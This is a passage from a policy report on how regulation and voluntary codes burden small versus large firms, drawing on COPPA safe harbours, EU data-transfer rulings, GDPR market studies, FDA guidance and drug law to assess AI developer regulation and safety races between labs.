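The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 generally requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. An industry group can write its own guidelines and ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to approve them. The FTC then treats a company that follows the approved guidelines as complying with the COPPA rule. This gives companies stronger protection than a GDPR code does. About half a dozen of these programmes operate, including one run by the video game industry's ratings board.

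Each programme sets its own fees and must review its members every year. A $5,000 membership fee, for example, would be 5% of revenue for a two-person app studio that earns $100,000, but trivial for a large toy company. The studio may still find membership worthwhile, because a COPPA violation can cost more than $50,000 and a programme will help it design a consent procedure.

The main weakness is that the companies the programmes police also pay them, which is the same conflict of interest as in private AI certification. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which ran one of the programmes alongside other privacy seals, of skipping annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. In 2021 another programme, Aristotle, withdrew after FTC staff warned that it might not have monitored its members properly.

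Certification doesn't reliably identify careful companies. When Irwin Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 free children's apps in 2018, they found that few belonged to a safe harbour programme and that potential violations were still common among those that did. An earlier study by the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's general website seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He blamed lax checks, which made the seal most attractive to sites that lacked a good reputation of their own. A competing seal with stricter requirements did better.

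Edelman's finding matters for proposals to let private bodies certify AI models. If certificates are easy to get, a careful small developer pays for one and gains little, because buyers can't distinguish it from a careless developer with the same certificate. The FTC has since tightened its supervision of safe harbour programmes. Rules adopted in 2025 require them to publish their membership lists, which should also make it easier to find out how many small companies join.

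### Protection that vanished twice

A company may lose its safe harbour even if it follows the rules. EU law restricts sending personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection, and the two cloud codes approved in 2021 don't solve that problem, according to DataGuidance (2021). Between 2000 and 2015, American companies could receive this data under the EU-US Safe Harbour. Each company promised to follow a set of privacy principles and renewed its promise every year with the US Commerce Department. From 2009, the fee was $200 for the first year and $100 for each year after that.

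Small firms could afford to join. In September 2013 the European Commission counted 3,246 members, about 60% of them with 250 employees or fewer. Membership later passed 4,000.

On 6 October 2015, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the decision underlying the Safe Harbour arrangement. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems had complained that American intelligence agencies could access Europeans' data held by Facebook. The court objected to the agencies' broad access and to the lack of legal remedies for Europeans. All participating companies lost the arrangement's protection, including small ones that had kept their commitments.

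Regulators gave companies until the end of January 2016 to find another solution. In June, Hamburg's data protection authority fined three companies, including Adobe and Unilever, between €8,000 and €11,000 each for changing too slowly.

The usual replacement was another set of standard clauses for international transfers, which the company had to put into its contracts with European customers and suppliers. Large companies had a head start. European regulators had already reviewed Microsoft's version for its business cloud services in 2014, for example.

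Nobody seems to have measured what the switch cost small Safe Harbour members. The closest figures come from a 2020 study by the New Economics Foundation and University College London, which estimated what British firms would pay for such clauses if data could no longer flow freely from the EU after Brexit. The average was £3,000 for a business with fewer than ten employees, £10,000 for a small one, £19,555 for a medium-sized one and £162,790 for a large one. The smallest firms would pay many times the old Safe Harbour fee, although that fee didn't cover the work of complying with the principles. A large firm would pay about 54 times as much as one of the smallest, but its revenue is often thousands of times greater.

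The successor, called the Privacy Shield, began in July 2016. By the time the Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020, more than 5,300 companies had joined, over 70% of them small or medium-sized according to the Commerce Department. This time they got no grace period. The court left the standard clauses in place but required companies to check whether the law of the receiving country undermined them. For transfers to the United States, that meant assessing American surveillance law, which a company with twenty employees is poorly equipped to do.

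The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, has existed since July 2023. In September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who appealed to the Court of Justice.

Cheap protection can therefore leave small firms exposed if it is withdrawn, since they have the most reason to rely on it and the fewest alternatives. Colorado's abandoned AI law similarly exposed firms that had prepared early to use its defence. Signatories of the European AI code have less to lose, because the code never protected them from liability, and much of their documentation would remain useful if the code were withdrawn or replaced.

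### How websites changed their suppliers

The best evidence on market structure concerns the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, videos and other services. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) scanned more than 27,000 popular websites just before the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018 and 13 more times by early December. Their software opened each homepage as if from France and recorded which suppliers the browser contacted.

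A week after the law took effect, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, about 15%. Three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, although companies had known the text for two years. Advertising suppliers lost the most, at 24%.

The market also became more concentrated, because sites mostly kept the biggest suppliers. This can happen even if no supplier gains a customer. Suppose one supplier serves 40 sites and three rivals serve 20 each. The sum of squared market shares, an index of concentration, is 2,800. The index stays the same if every supplier loses 15% of its sites, but rises to about 3,150 if the leader keeps all 40 and each rival falls to 15.

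Johnson and colleagues found that the concentration index for all suppliers rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. These values are low because the researchers treated the whole industry as one market and most sites use many suppliers at once. In advertising, the index rose by 25%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, then dropped one of the two, kept Google 98.9% of the time. In social media, sites that made the same kind of choice kept Facebook 87.2% of the time. Concentration among suppliers other than Google and Facebook fell by 6%.

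Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, when the number of suppliers and overall concentration were back to about their starting levels. Among the larger categories, only advertising, which regulators had criticised most, remained clearly affected, with 6% fewer suppliers per site and a concentration index 6% higher. Sites also used more than twice as many suppliers of privacy compliance tools as before, though from a tiny base.

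This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Websites outside Europe couldn't serve as one, because the GDPR also covers foreign sites that target Europeans, and some sites changed how they treated all visitors. The sudden drop is hard to explain without the law. The later recovery is harder to interpret, because sites had been adding suppliers for years and might have added even more without the GDPR.

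Christian Peukert and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2022 with different data. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. Almost all suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its share rose in advertising and visitor statistics. Johnson and colleagues had observed sites as a French visitor would, but Peukert's team observed them as an American would, so their data show that the law's effects reached people it doesn't protect. The agreement between the two studies also makes it less likely that the finding results from a quirk of either method.

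Klaus Miller, Karlo Lukic and Bernd Skiera (2025) compared 294 publishers, some subject to the GDPR and some not, until the end of 2019. Tracking grew in both groups, but less among publishers under the GDPR, which ended up with about four fewer trackers each (15%) than they would otherwise have had. The recovery that Johnson's team saw may therefore have hidden a lasting effect. But Miller and colleagues found only a limited effect on advertising trackers, the category where Johnson's team found the largest one.

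None of these studies shows how prices changed. Google's higher market share is a reason to suspect entrenchment, but in most categories the rise in concentration was too brief to count as a lasting advantage.

### Did the GDPR remove a third of all apps?

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) make a much larger claim about small software developers in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell from 2.8 million in late 2017 to about 1.9 million a year later. New app arrivals fell by 47%.

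The apps that disappeared around the deadline had only about 3.3% of the market between them, and the apps that were never released may matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. If developers could predict which apps would fail, the cost of complying with the law would have deterred mainly those. Janßen and colleagues concluded that success is largely unpredictable and that the law prevented many useful apps along with the useless ones. Using a model of consumer demand, they estimated that users lose about a third of the value they get from apps in the long run, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

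Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed this, pointing out that Google was removing apps from its Play Store at the same time. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing copies and apps without privacy policies. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day nearly two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, showed no comparable fall. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so a European law seems an unlikely reason for developers to withdraw apps worldwide.

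Janßen and colleagues found that 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared in the year after the GDPR took effect. For developers in six countries far from the EU in language or culture, including Japan and India, the figure was between 38% and 50%. Janßen and colleagues took this as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same pattern.

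The clean-up doesn't explain everything. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as those that asked for none (30% against 16%), though Google's own privacy rules could account for some of that. The number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, which Google doesn't control. The claimed number of disappearing apps is therefore probably much too high, but the claim about missing new apps is better supported. Even so, new arrivals had started to fall on both platforms before the law took effect, possibly because developers were preparing for it or because new ideas for apps were running out.

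Janßen's team surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, and 85% complained of administrative burdens and 48% of extra costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already given up.

Company financial data show a similar pattern. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022) estimated that the GDPR cut profits by about 8% on average at companies that sold to the EU. They found a larger effect on small technology companies and no significant effect on the largest ones.

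### The law, the codes and the confusion

The website and app studies measured the effects of a binding law with large fines, so these changes are not evidence about codes of practice. No EU-wide code existed until May 2021, and by then both sets of studies had stopped collecting data. If anything, they show what happened to small firms without a code to help them, but no study has compared an industry that had a code with one that didn't.

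The law's effects are harder to separate from the effects of confusion about it. More than a third of the German developers said they didn't know the regulation's details. One had removed several small apps to reduce risk, blaming an uncertain and opaque legal situation. The EDPB did not clarify which foreign websites counted as targeting Europeans until November 2018, six months after the deadline. Even in 2024, the European Commission found that authorities in three countries held three different views on the legal basis for using personal data in clinical trials.

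Websites with a small share of European visitors cut more suppliers than sites with a large share, which also suggests excessive caution. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue. A company that earns €1 billion, of which €50 million comes from the EU, could face a fine of €40 million, or 80% of its European revenue. If it earned the whole €1 billion in the EU, the same fine would be 4% of its European revenue. The AI Act's fines for model makers also depend on worldwide revenue, so a developer with few European customers might be similarly cautious or leave the EU market.

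The recovery during 2018 has two possible explanations. Websites may have cut too much at first because they didn't know what the law required, as Calfee and Craswell's theory of vague duties predicts, and then relaxed as common practices emerged. In that case, a clear code in May 2018 would have spared small suppliers six months of lost business. Or websites may have noticed that nobody was enforcing the law. Regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. If so, a code would have changed little, and small suppliers regained their customers only because the law wasn't working.

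### Would buyers of AI models also prefer the largest suppliers?

A website may be held responsible if it passes visitors' data to a careless supplier. It can't easily inspect how dozens of suppliers handle data, so it may keep the ones with large legal departments and drop the rest. Smaller suppliers would then lose customers even if they comply just as well. This would differ from the usual fixed-cost explanation, because a supplier could lose sales without spending anything on compliance.

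Johnson and colleagues suggest this motive but didn't measure it, though some of their results are consistent with it. Concentration rose by 19% among suppliers that probably used personal data and by only 6% among the others. It also rose by similar amounts on sites with and without a tool for managing consent, so websites, not their visitors, seem to have made the choice. But sites may have kept Google because it earned them more money. They also didn't always keep the largest supplier. Taboola, the leader in adverts that look like articles, survived only 22% of its contests with rivals, although there were just 23 of them.

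An application builder choosing an AI model is in a similar position. Suppose a small model maker charges €10,000 a year less than a frontier lab for an equally good model. The builder thinks that choosing the small maker adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a €2 million loss from a fine or lawsuit. That is an expected cost of €20,000 a year, which exceeds the saving, so the builder buys from the lab. If the small maker could show that it follows a respected code, and this cut the perceived extra risk to 0.2 points, the expected cost would fall to €4,000 and the small maker would win the sale. A code can therefore weaken buyers' preference for large suppliers if small developers can afford to follow it and buyers trust it. If only the large labs sign, the code would strengthen that preference.

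Large suppliers can also offer customers legal protection that a code can't. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promise to defend many business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. A developer worth €5 million can make the same promise, but it couldn't pay a €20 million judgment.

Other features of the AI market weaken the comparison. Websites used so many suppliers that they could drop a few with little disruption, whereas a company that relies on one model has to replace that model if it drops it. A builder can also run an open model on its own computers, which keeps customer data from the model's maker but requires staff who can do this. And the largest labs don't all look safe at the moment, since OpenAI and Anthropic are the two companies facing questions from regulators in both Brussels and Washington.

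When the EU Cloud Code won approval in 2021, a legal commentary on JD Supra predicted that cloud customers would demand it. Five years later only 23 providers had services on the register, so most customers probably don't insist on it. Those that do may be large companies and public bodies, which would explain why most of the listed providers serve them.

No known published study has tested any of this for AI. Testing it would be harder than the website research, because researchers can use a browser to see which suppliers a site contacts, but they usually can't tell whose model a company's chatbot runs on. They would need purchasing records or a survey of buyers, ideally from both before and after August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model makers.

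## Medicines and medical devices: regulatory guidance and the cost of going first

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine or high-risk medical device before anyone can sell it. The underlying laws are binding, but the FDA explains much of what it expects in optional guidance. The FDA records when each application arrives and when it makes a decision, so economists can estimate how much time companies lose when the rules are vague.

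### Guidance that binds neither side

The FDA describes guidance as its "current thinking" on a topic. According to the FDA's *Background* page, guidance covers topics such as how to design and test a product and what to put in an application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), guidance does not bind the public or the FDA. A company may use a method other than the one in the guidance if it satisfies the law, and the FDA is willing to discuss it.

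Companies often follow guidance anyway. FDA staff may depart from it only with good reason and a supervisor's agreement, so a company that follows it knows roughly what the reviewer will look for. A company that uses its own method has to explain it, which can lead to questions and delay.

Suppose a start-up spends $1 million a month while it waits for approval. Using a different test from the one in the guidance would save it $500,000 but add a 30% chance of another three months of questions from the regulator. The expected cost of that delay is $900,000, so the start-up should expect to spend less by following the guidance. A large company might make the same choice, but it can pay for a delay out of its other sales.

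### What the first device pays

The economist Ariel Stern measured the cost of going first in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). An earlier version, Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, covers 847 high-risk devices whose makers applied to the FDA between 1977 and 2007. The devices fell into 249 product codes, the narrow categories the FDA uses to sort devices.

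The first device in a product code spent 34% longer under review, or 7.2 months, than the first device submitted after its approval. Stern found no significant delay for later devices.

Bringing a high-risk device to market cost about $94 million on average, according to an industry survey that Stern cites. Tying up that much money for another 7.2 months costs at least $6.7 million, or about 7% of the total. But the first device had the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years, so going first could still be profitable.

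Stern used heart devices to test whether the first device takes longer because the FDA needs time to understand a new technology. The test relied on product codes that cover the same basic technology. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it gave some later models new codes because their design had changed, for example by adding a second electrode. The first device in such a code still took longer to approve, although the FDA had understood defibrillators for years.

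Across eight such technologies, being first in a product code added five to seven months, but being the first device of its technology had no measurable effect. With only eight technologies, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, Stern plausibly attributes most of the delay to uncertainty about what an application should contain and how the FDA will judge it. She cites Acorn Cardiovascular, which believed in 2002 that its device for shrinking enlarged hearts was close to approval. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

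Medicines showed the opposite pattern. Among 693 drugs, reviews took about 2% longer for each later place in the order of entry. The required contents of a drug application have been well defined for decades, so the first company to treat a disease in a new way still knows what to submit.

### What changed when guidance appeared

Stern also studied four guidance documents on heart devices, published between 2008 and 2010. Reviews became shorter for all four types of device.

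| Device | Average review before guidance | Average review after | Devices studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-coated stents (tubes that hold an artery open) | 15.4 months | 8.8 months | 9 |
| Other stents | 13.5 months | 8.0 months | 42 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 months | 9.0 months | 6 |
| Catheters that destroy faulty heart tissue | 14.3 months | 9.4 months | 7 |

When Stern matched these devices with similar ones that never had guidance, her lowest estimate was a reduction of 6.1 months, or 41%. But only 15 of the 64 devices came after the guidance. The FDA may also have written guidance for the device types it already understood best, and their reviews would have become faster anyway.

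The 41% estimate may also leave out some slow reviews. Stern ended her main sample in 2007 because more recent data would include only the fastest approvals, and all the devices submitted after the guidance are more recent than that. Matching devices by year of application should reduce this bias, but 41% is probably best read as a rough figure.

The guidance also came too late for the first applicants. The first maker of a drug-coated stent applied in 2002, but the FDA did not publish its criteria until 2008, after five companies had applied and four had won approval. Vague rules had therefore slowed the early applicants, and the clear criteria that followed helped their competitors.

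### Which firms went first

A long delay is harder on a company with little money. A start-up that spends $1 million a month and has $6 million left can't survive a seven-month delay without new investors. Stern therefore expected small firms to avoid going first, and checked this among makers of heart devices. She defined small firms as private companies with revenue of up to $500 million and no larger parent. Small firms made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers, depending on how she treated firms that were later bought.

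The difference was in the same direction under all three of her definitions, but it was only weakly significant under two of them and could easily be due to chance under the third.

FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reported that, in a comparison from a 2015 version of the study, small firms made up 36% to 55% of pioneers in medicines. That fits the idea that small firms go first more readily when they know what the regulator wants. But drug patents also tend to be stronger than device patents, and small biotechnology firms can often sell a promising drug to a large company before it reaches the market.

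Unclear rules can have the opposite effect when a firm may be able to launch without asking a regulator. *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, found that careful pharmaceutical companies held back and left more of the field to start-ups. One start-up's chief executive told the interviewers that others had advised "avoiding regulatory-heavy pathways as much as possible". Some small AI developers may likewise go first because they worry less about the law.

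### Do frontier labs pay for everyone else?

Frontier labs are often the first to face new AI duties. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, may now have to pay lawyers to settle whether the AI Act covers accidents during testing. If the European Commission publishes its reasoning, a mid-sized developer can learn the answer for free.

This works only if the answer becomes public. A lab that settles a question in a private meeting with officials gains knowledge that its competitors lack, and it can reuse that knowledge. If it releases ten models a year, it bears the burden of going first only on the first model and can apply what it learned to the other nine.

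Evidence from devices suggests that such knowledge spreads slowly. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied established types of device that the FDA moved into categories with lighter rules. When moderate requirements replaced the strictest ones, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140% to 315% compared with similar devices. Innovation increased most among smaller firms with less regulatory experience. Rogers infers that knowledge of how to satisfy the FDA tends to stay inside experienced companies, which can use it for several products.

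Smaller developers also face some questions that no frontier lab will settle for them. The first downstream modifier to cross the European one-third threshold may well be small, and it will have to find out what documentation "for the change only" means. Stern found, for defibrillators, that a new legal category caused delay even when the technology was familiar. A modifier could face the same problem with a model that regulators already know well.

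Most smaller developers have no model with systemic risk, so they gain little from what frontier labs learn about the heaviest duties. Mid-sized developers approaching the frontier stand to gain most, but they also risk inheriting guidance designed for a frontier lab's staff and budget.

### The drug law of 1962

Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused hundreds of birth defects in Europe. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the new law also required them to prove that it worked, usually through controlled trials. It gave the FDA authority over how companies ran those trials and removed a 180-day limit on the agency's power to reject an application, according to Danzon and Keuffel's review of drug regulation. These requirements were binding, so the results show what happens when firms can't decline a costly rule.

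Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American drug companies of different sizes, measured by research spending. He used British productivity trends to separate the FDA's influence from other changes, such as a shortage of promising ideas. Britain was a useful comparison because it had a strong drug industry and didn't require proof that drugs worked until 1971.

Thomas found that regulation had "devastating" effects on the research productivity of smaller companies. The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently gained overall because weaker competition raised their sales enough to more than offset the loss.

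Danzon and Keuffel describe an earlier industry-wide study by Thomas, Grabowski and Vernon, who found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell between 1960–61 and 1966–70 to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. The researchers estimated that the law had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 2.3.

In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon (1977) counted how many companies still launched new drugs and measured innovation by a new drug's sales in its first three years.

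| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs launched | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that launched at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of innovation | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The four largest companies' new drugs earned about $293 million in the first period and $354 million in the last, while other companies' earnings from new drugs fell from about $927 million to $373 million. These figures don't isolate the effect of the law, and with only 76 drugs in the last period, a few very successful ones could have changed the shares considerably.

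Large drug companies could also avoid some of the delay by launching abroad first. In 1960–62, two thirds of the American-discovered drugs on sale in Britain had reached the American market first. By 1972–74, about two thirds had reached America later than Britain or not at all. American law banned the export of unapproved drugs, so a company needed a foreign factory, or a partner with one, to launch abroad first. An AI developer of any size can offer a model online in one country and block users in another, so avoiding a strict market gives large AI firms less of an advantage than it gave large drug companies.

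Thomas's finding is the closest match so far to the theory of raising rivals' costs. But large firms can apparently profit from a rule they did not ask for. The law grew out of congressional hearings on drug prices and on drugs that might not work, which the big companies had little reason to welcome.

Their advantage didn't close the industry to newcomers for good. Danzon and Keuffel note that thousands of small firms entered in the two decades before their review. Advances in biology gave those firms new products to develop, although the FDA still required proof that drugs worked.

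None of these figures measures the benefit to patients. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the law's benefits were far smaller than its costs, but Danzon and Keuffel warn that his method may have understated the benefits and overstated the costs. For devices, *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared the United States with the European Union, which required less testing. It found that the stricter American tests gave buyers valuable information, and estimated that Europe would gain from more testing.

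### How a marketing code became law

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) represents large research-based drug companies. In 2002 it adopted a voluntary code that limited the meals, gifts and consulting payments its members could offer doctors. The following year, the inspector general of the federal health department told drug makers that following the code would help show good faith under laws against fraud.

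Since July 2005, California law has required drug companies to run a compliance programme that includes policies for following the PhRMA Code, even if they don't belong to PhRMA. Each company must set a yearly limit on what it gives a doctor, publish its programme and declare every year that it complies.

The law also covers later versions of the code, and companies have six months to adjust their programmes when PhRMA revises it. For example, when PhRMA, a private association, banned branded pens and mugs from 2009, non-members covered by the California law had to follow the ban too. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Nevada later drew on the code in their own rules.

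No known study has measured what this cost non-members. Suppose a company spends $2,000 a year per sales representative on gifts that the code bans. A company with 5,000 representatives saves $10 million by stopping, so it gains $8 million if its compliance programme costs $2 million. A company with 20 representatives saves $40,000, so it loses $160,000 if its programme costs $200,000, although larger rivals can no longer outspend it on gifts to doctors.

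The PhRMA Code took only three years to become part of a legal duty. If lawmakers used the White House accord as a draft, smaller AI developers could likewise be legally bound by terms that only six large companies have signed. A law could avoid this by exempting small firms, or by fixing which version of the text applies so that the signatories couldn't change everyone's duties later.

### Fee waivers, meetings and shared evidence

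The FDA charges companies for reviewing their applications but charges small companies less. In the 2025 fiscal year, the standard fee for a new high-risk device was $540,783. A business with sales of up to $100 million paid $135,196, and one with sales of up to $30 million paid nothing for its first application. A drug company with fewer than 500 employees can also have the fee for its first application waived.

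These discounts are small compared with the cost of vague rules. The small device company saves about $406,000, while Stern put the cost of going first at $6.7 million or more. Guidance clear enough to cut the pioneer's delay by a tenth would be worth more to the company than the discount. The company also gets the waiver only when it applies, after it has paid for its trials.

The evidence for hiring more reviewers is better. A 1992 law introduced fees for drug applications, which paid for more FDA staff. Danzon and Keuffel report research by Mary Olson, who found that after the law, a company's characteristics no longer predicted how long its review took. This suggests that some firms had an advantage that faster reviews helped remove. Congress reduced the fees for smaller firms only later, so Olson's result doesn't show that discounts work.

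Companies can also meet the FDA before they apply. A device maker can describe its planned trial and ask, free of charge, whether the FDA sees a problem. Stern recommends such early contact, and regulatory consultants told her they often recommend it too, but she had no data on whether it shortens reviews.

The FDA's Fast Track programme offers extra meetings to companies developing drugs for serious diseases that lack good treatments. Danzon and Keuffel cite an estimate that the programme cut development time by about two and a half years. Companies of any size can use it, and drugs in the programme often get other help, so the estimate is weak evidence of what the meetings alone do for small firms.

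A more powerful form of relief lets followers reuse the pioneer's evidence. Since 1984, a company that copies an existing drug has only had to show that its version is equivalent, without repeating the trials. In return, the original maker can receive up to five extra years of patent protection, and competitors must wait to rely on its data. Copies rose from 19% of American prescriptions in 1984 to 80% in 2011. Danzon and Keuffel also credit the rise to state laws and insurers, which encouraged pharmacists to dispense the cheaper version.

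AI law has no such bargain. The European code's testing exemption for "similarly safe" models comes closest, but it mostly lets established labs reuse their own evidence. Frontier labs also have little reason to share their test results, because nobody compensates them for lowering their competitors' costs.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A manufacturer can't sell a medical device until the FDA approves it, so confusion about the requirements delays its revenue. In Europe and the United States, an AI developer can generally release a model without a regulator's permission. Vague duties lead instead to legal fees, excessive caution or a later fine, none of which appear in a record of approval dates. Going first may even be profitable, since the developer can win customers while officials decide what the rules mean. A law that required approval before release, as the proposed MONITOR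 Act would, could cause AI developers the kind of delays that Stern measured among device makers.

The FDA also learns from the approval system because it has to decide on each application. By the time it wrote its guidance on drug-coated stents, it had examined five of them. The AI Office can leave a difficult question open until a case forces it to decide, so smaller developers might wait longer for the kind of clear guidance that later device makers eventually received.

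Medicine also has agreed tests of harm. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials, the first with 20 to 80 people and the last with hundreds or thousands. Researchers usually compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, and count deaths, side effects and recoveries. Device trials vary more, but the FDA can check whether a stent keeps an artery open. Guidance for AI developers can specify how long to test a model and how to report the results, but it can't yet specify a test that reliably shows whether the model is safe enough.

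A drug also stays the same after approval, and patients take it for a known condition, so evidence from the trials remains useful for years. AI developers update their models often, and customers use them for tasks that nobody tested. A small developer that follows today's guidance closely may have to repeat much of the work for its next model.

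## Whether uneven burdens make developers compete on safety

A rule that burdens one developer more than another can change how carefully both work. Developers compete on safety when they gain or lose customers, staff or official approval depending on how safe they are. They can also compete by testing less and releasing sooner.

If frontier labs bear most of the burden, as they do under the American revenue thresholds, they may slow down and lose ground to smaller, less careful competitors. If smaller developers bear most of it, some may drop out, and the remaining labs may feel less pressure to rush. That would entrench the remaining labs, but it might make AI safer. A public code could also help buyers recognise and reward careful developers, or it could become a checklist that mainly rewards paperwork.

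Among smaller developers, mid-sized model makers close behind the frontier matter most to this question, because firms that build apps on someone else's model aren't racing to build the most capable model.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

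Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth se, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster likelier. That costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

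s = µ ÷ (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. Each of the five is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks. If enmity falls to 0.5, the five choose 0.8.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the top team's safety level depends on how close the race is. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ ÷ e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At e = 1, it chooses 0.6 if its lead is 0.6, but only 0.3 if its lead is 0.3. If it took more care than that, the second team would benefit from dropping its own precautions to overtake it.

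The table gives the risk of disaster at e = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas. When µ is high, ability matters much more than skipping precautions.

| µ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases risk, except at µ = 10 when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

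Information about what models can do also tends to add risk, which is a drawback of codes that make labs publish it. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to agree on limits.

#### Adding a regulator

The paper's model has no regulator, but it is easy to add one. Without regulation, a leader with a lead of 0.6 and e = 1 chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40%. If the law requires a level of at least 0.8 from the leader only, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.2. It will do so because it gets nothing if the leader wins, and the risk rises to about 80%.

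If the same minimum applies to both teams, the leader can choose complete safety and still win, so the risk falls to zero. A minimum for the second team alone would have the same effect. In this model, burdening only the leader is the worst option, and that is roughly what the American state laws do.

That conclusion assumes that the first team to finish takes the only prize, that precautions always cost speed and never win customers, and that every team draws its capability from the same range, so each has a real chance of winning. In practice, AI developers sell one model after another, and a lab whose agent breaks into a customer's network may lose sales. Most smaller developers also have almost no chance of reaching the frontier first, so driving fifty application builders out of business would not reduce the number of teams in the race or give the labs extra time.

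Followers might take more risks even without a winner-takes-all race, though. In Hakenes and Schnabel's theory of banking, small banks take more risk when a cheaper method strengthens their large competitor.

### How close the followers are

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated closed models' real lead from benchmark scores. On 3 December 2026, the best model with downloadable parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models, measured by public release dates.

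A rule that delayed every leading closed model by 30 days would shorten that lead by a third. The loss would happen only once, since later models would be late by the same 30 days. A burden that slowed the leaders' progress by 10% would keep shrinking the lead and close it in about two and a half years. Both calculations assume that followers keep up their own pace, but they may slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' models and published research.

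Burdening the leading labs therefore has a limited effect. If a rule keeps a dangerous ability out of closed models, a downloadable model may offer it a few months later. The delay still has some value, for example by giving developers time to repair software before attackers get better tools.

Followers aren't necessarily careless, however. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot deliberately gave up some performance, although it has signed neither the European code nor the White House accord.

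Its method suits a downloadable model, because users can often train away a model's refusals but have to put missing knowledge back themselves. Still, even after the cut, the new model is far better at hacking than the previous one, which scored only 33% on the same test. Moonshot's motive is unclear. It may have been worried about misuse, foreign customers or its own government, and only concern about foreign customers would be safety competition in the ordinary commercial sense.

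### What happened when chemical companies adopted a code

The American chemical industry has had a voluntary safety code, Responsible Care, since 1989, and its members' pollution is on public record. The industry's reputation collapsed after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In response, its main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, introduced the code and made it a condition of membership.

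The programme contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Companies set their own goals and assessed their own progress. In its first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) followed 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The study weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business. Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as were companies that polluted more than their peers.

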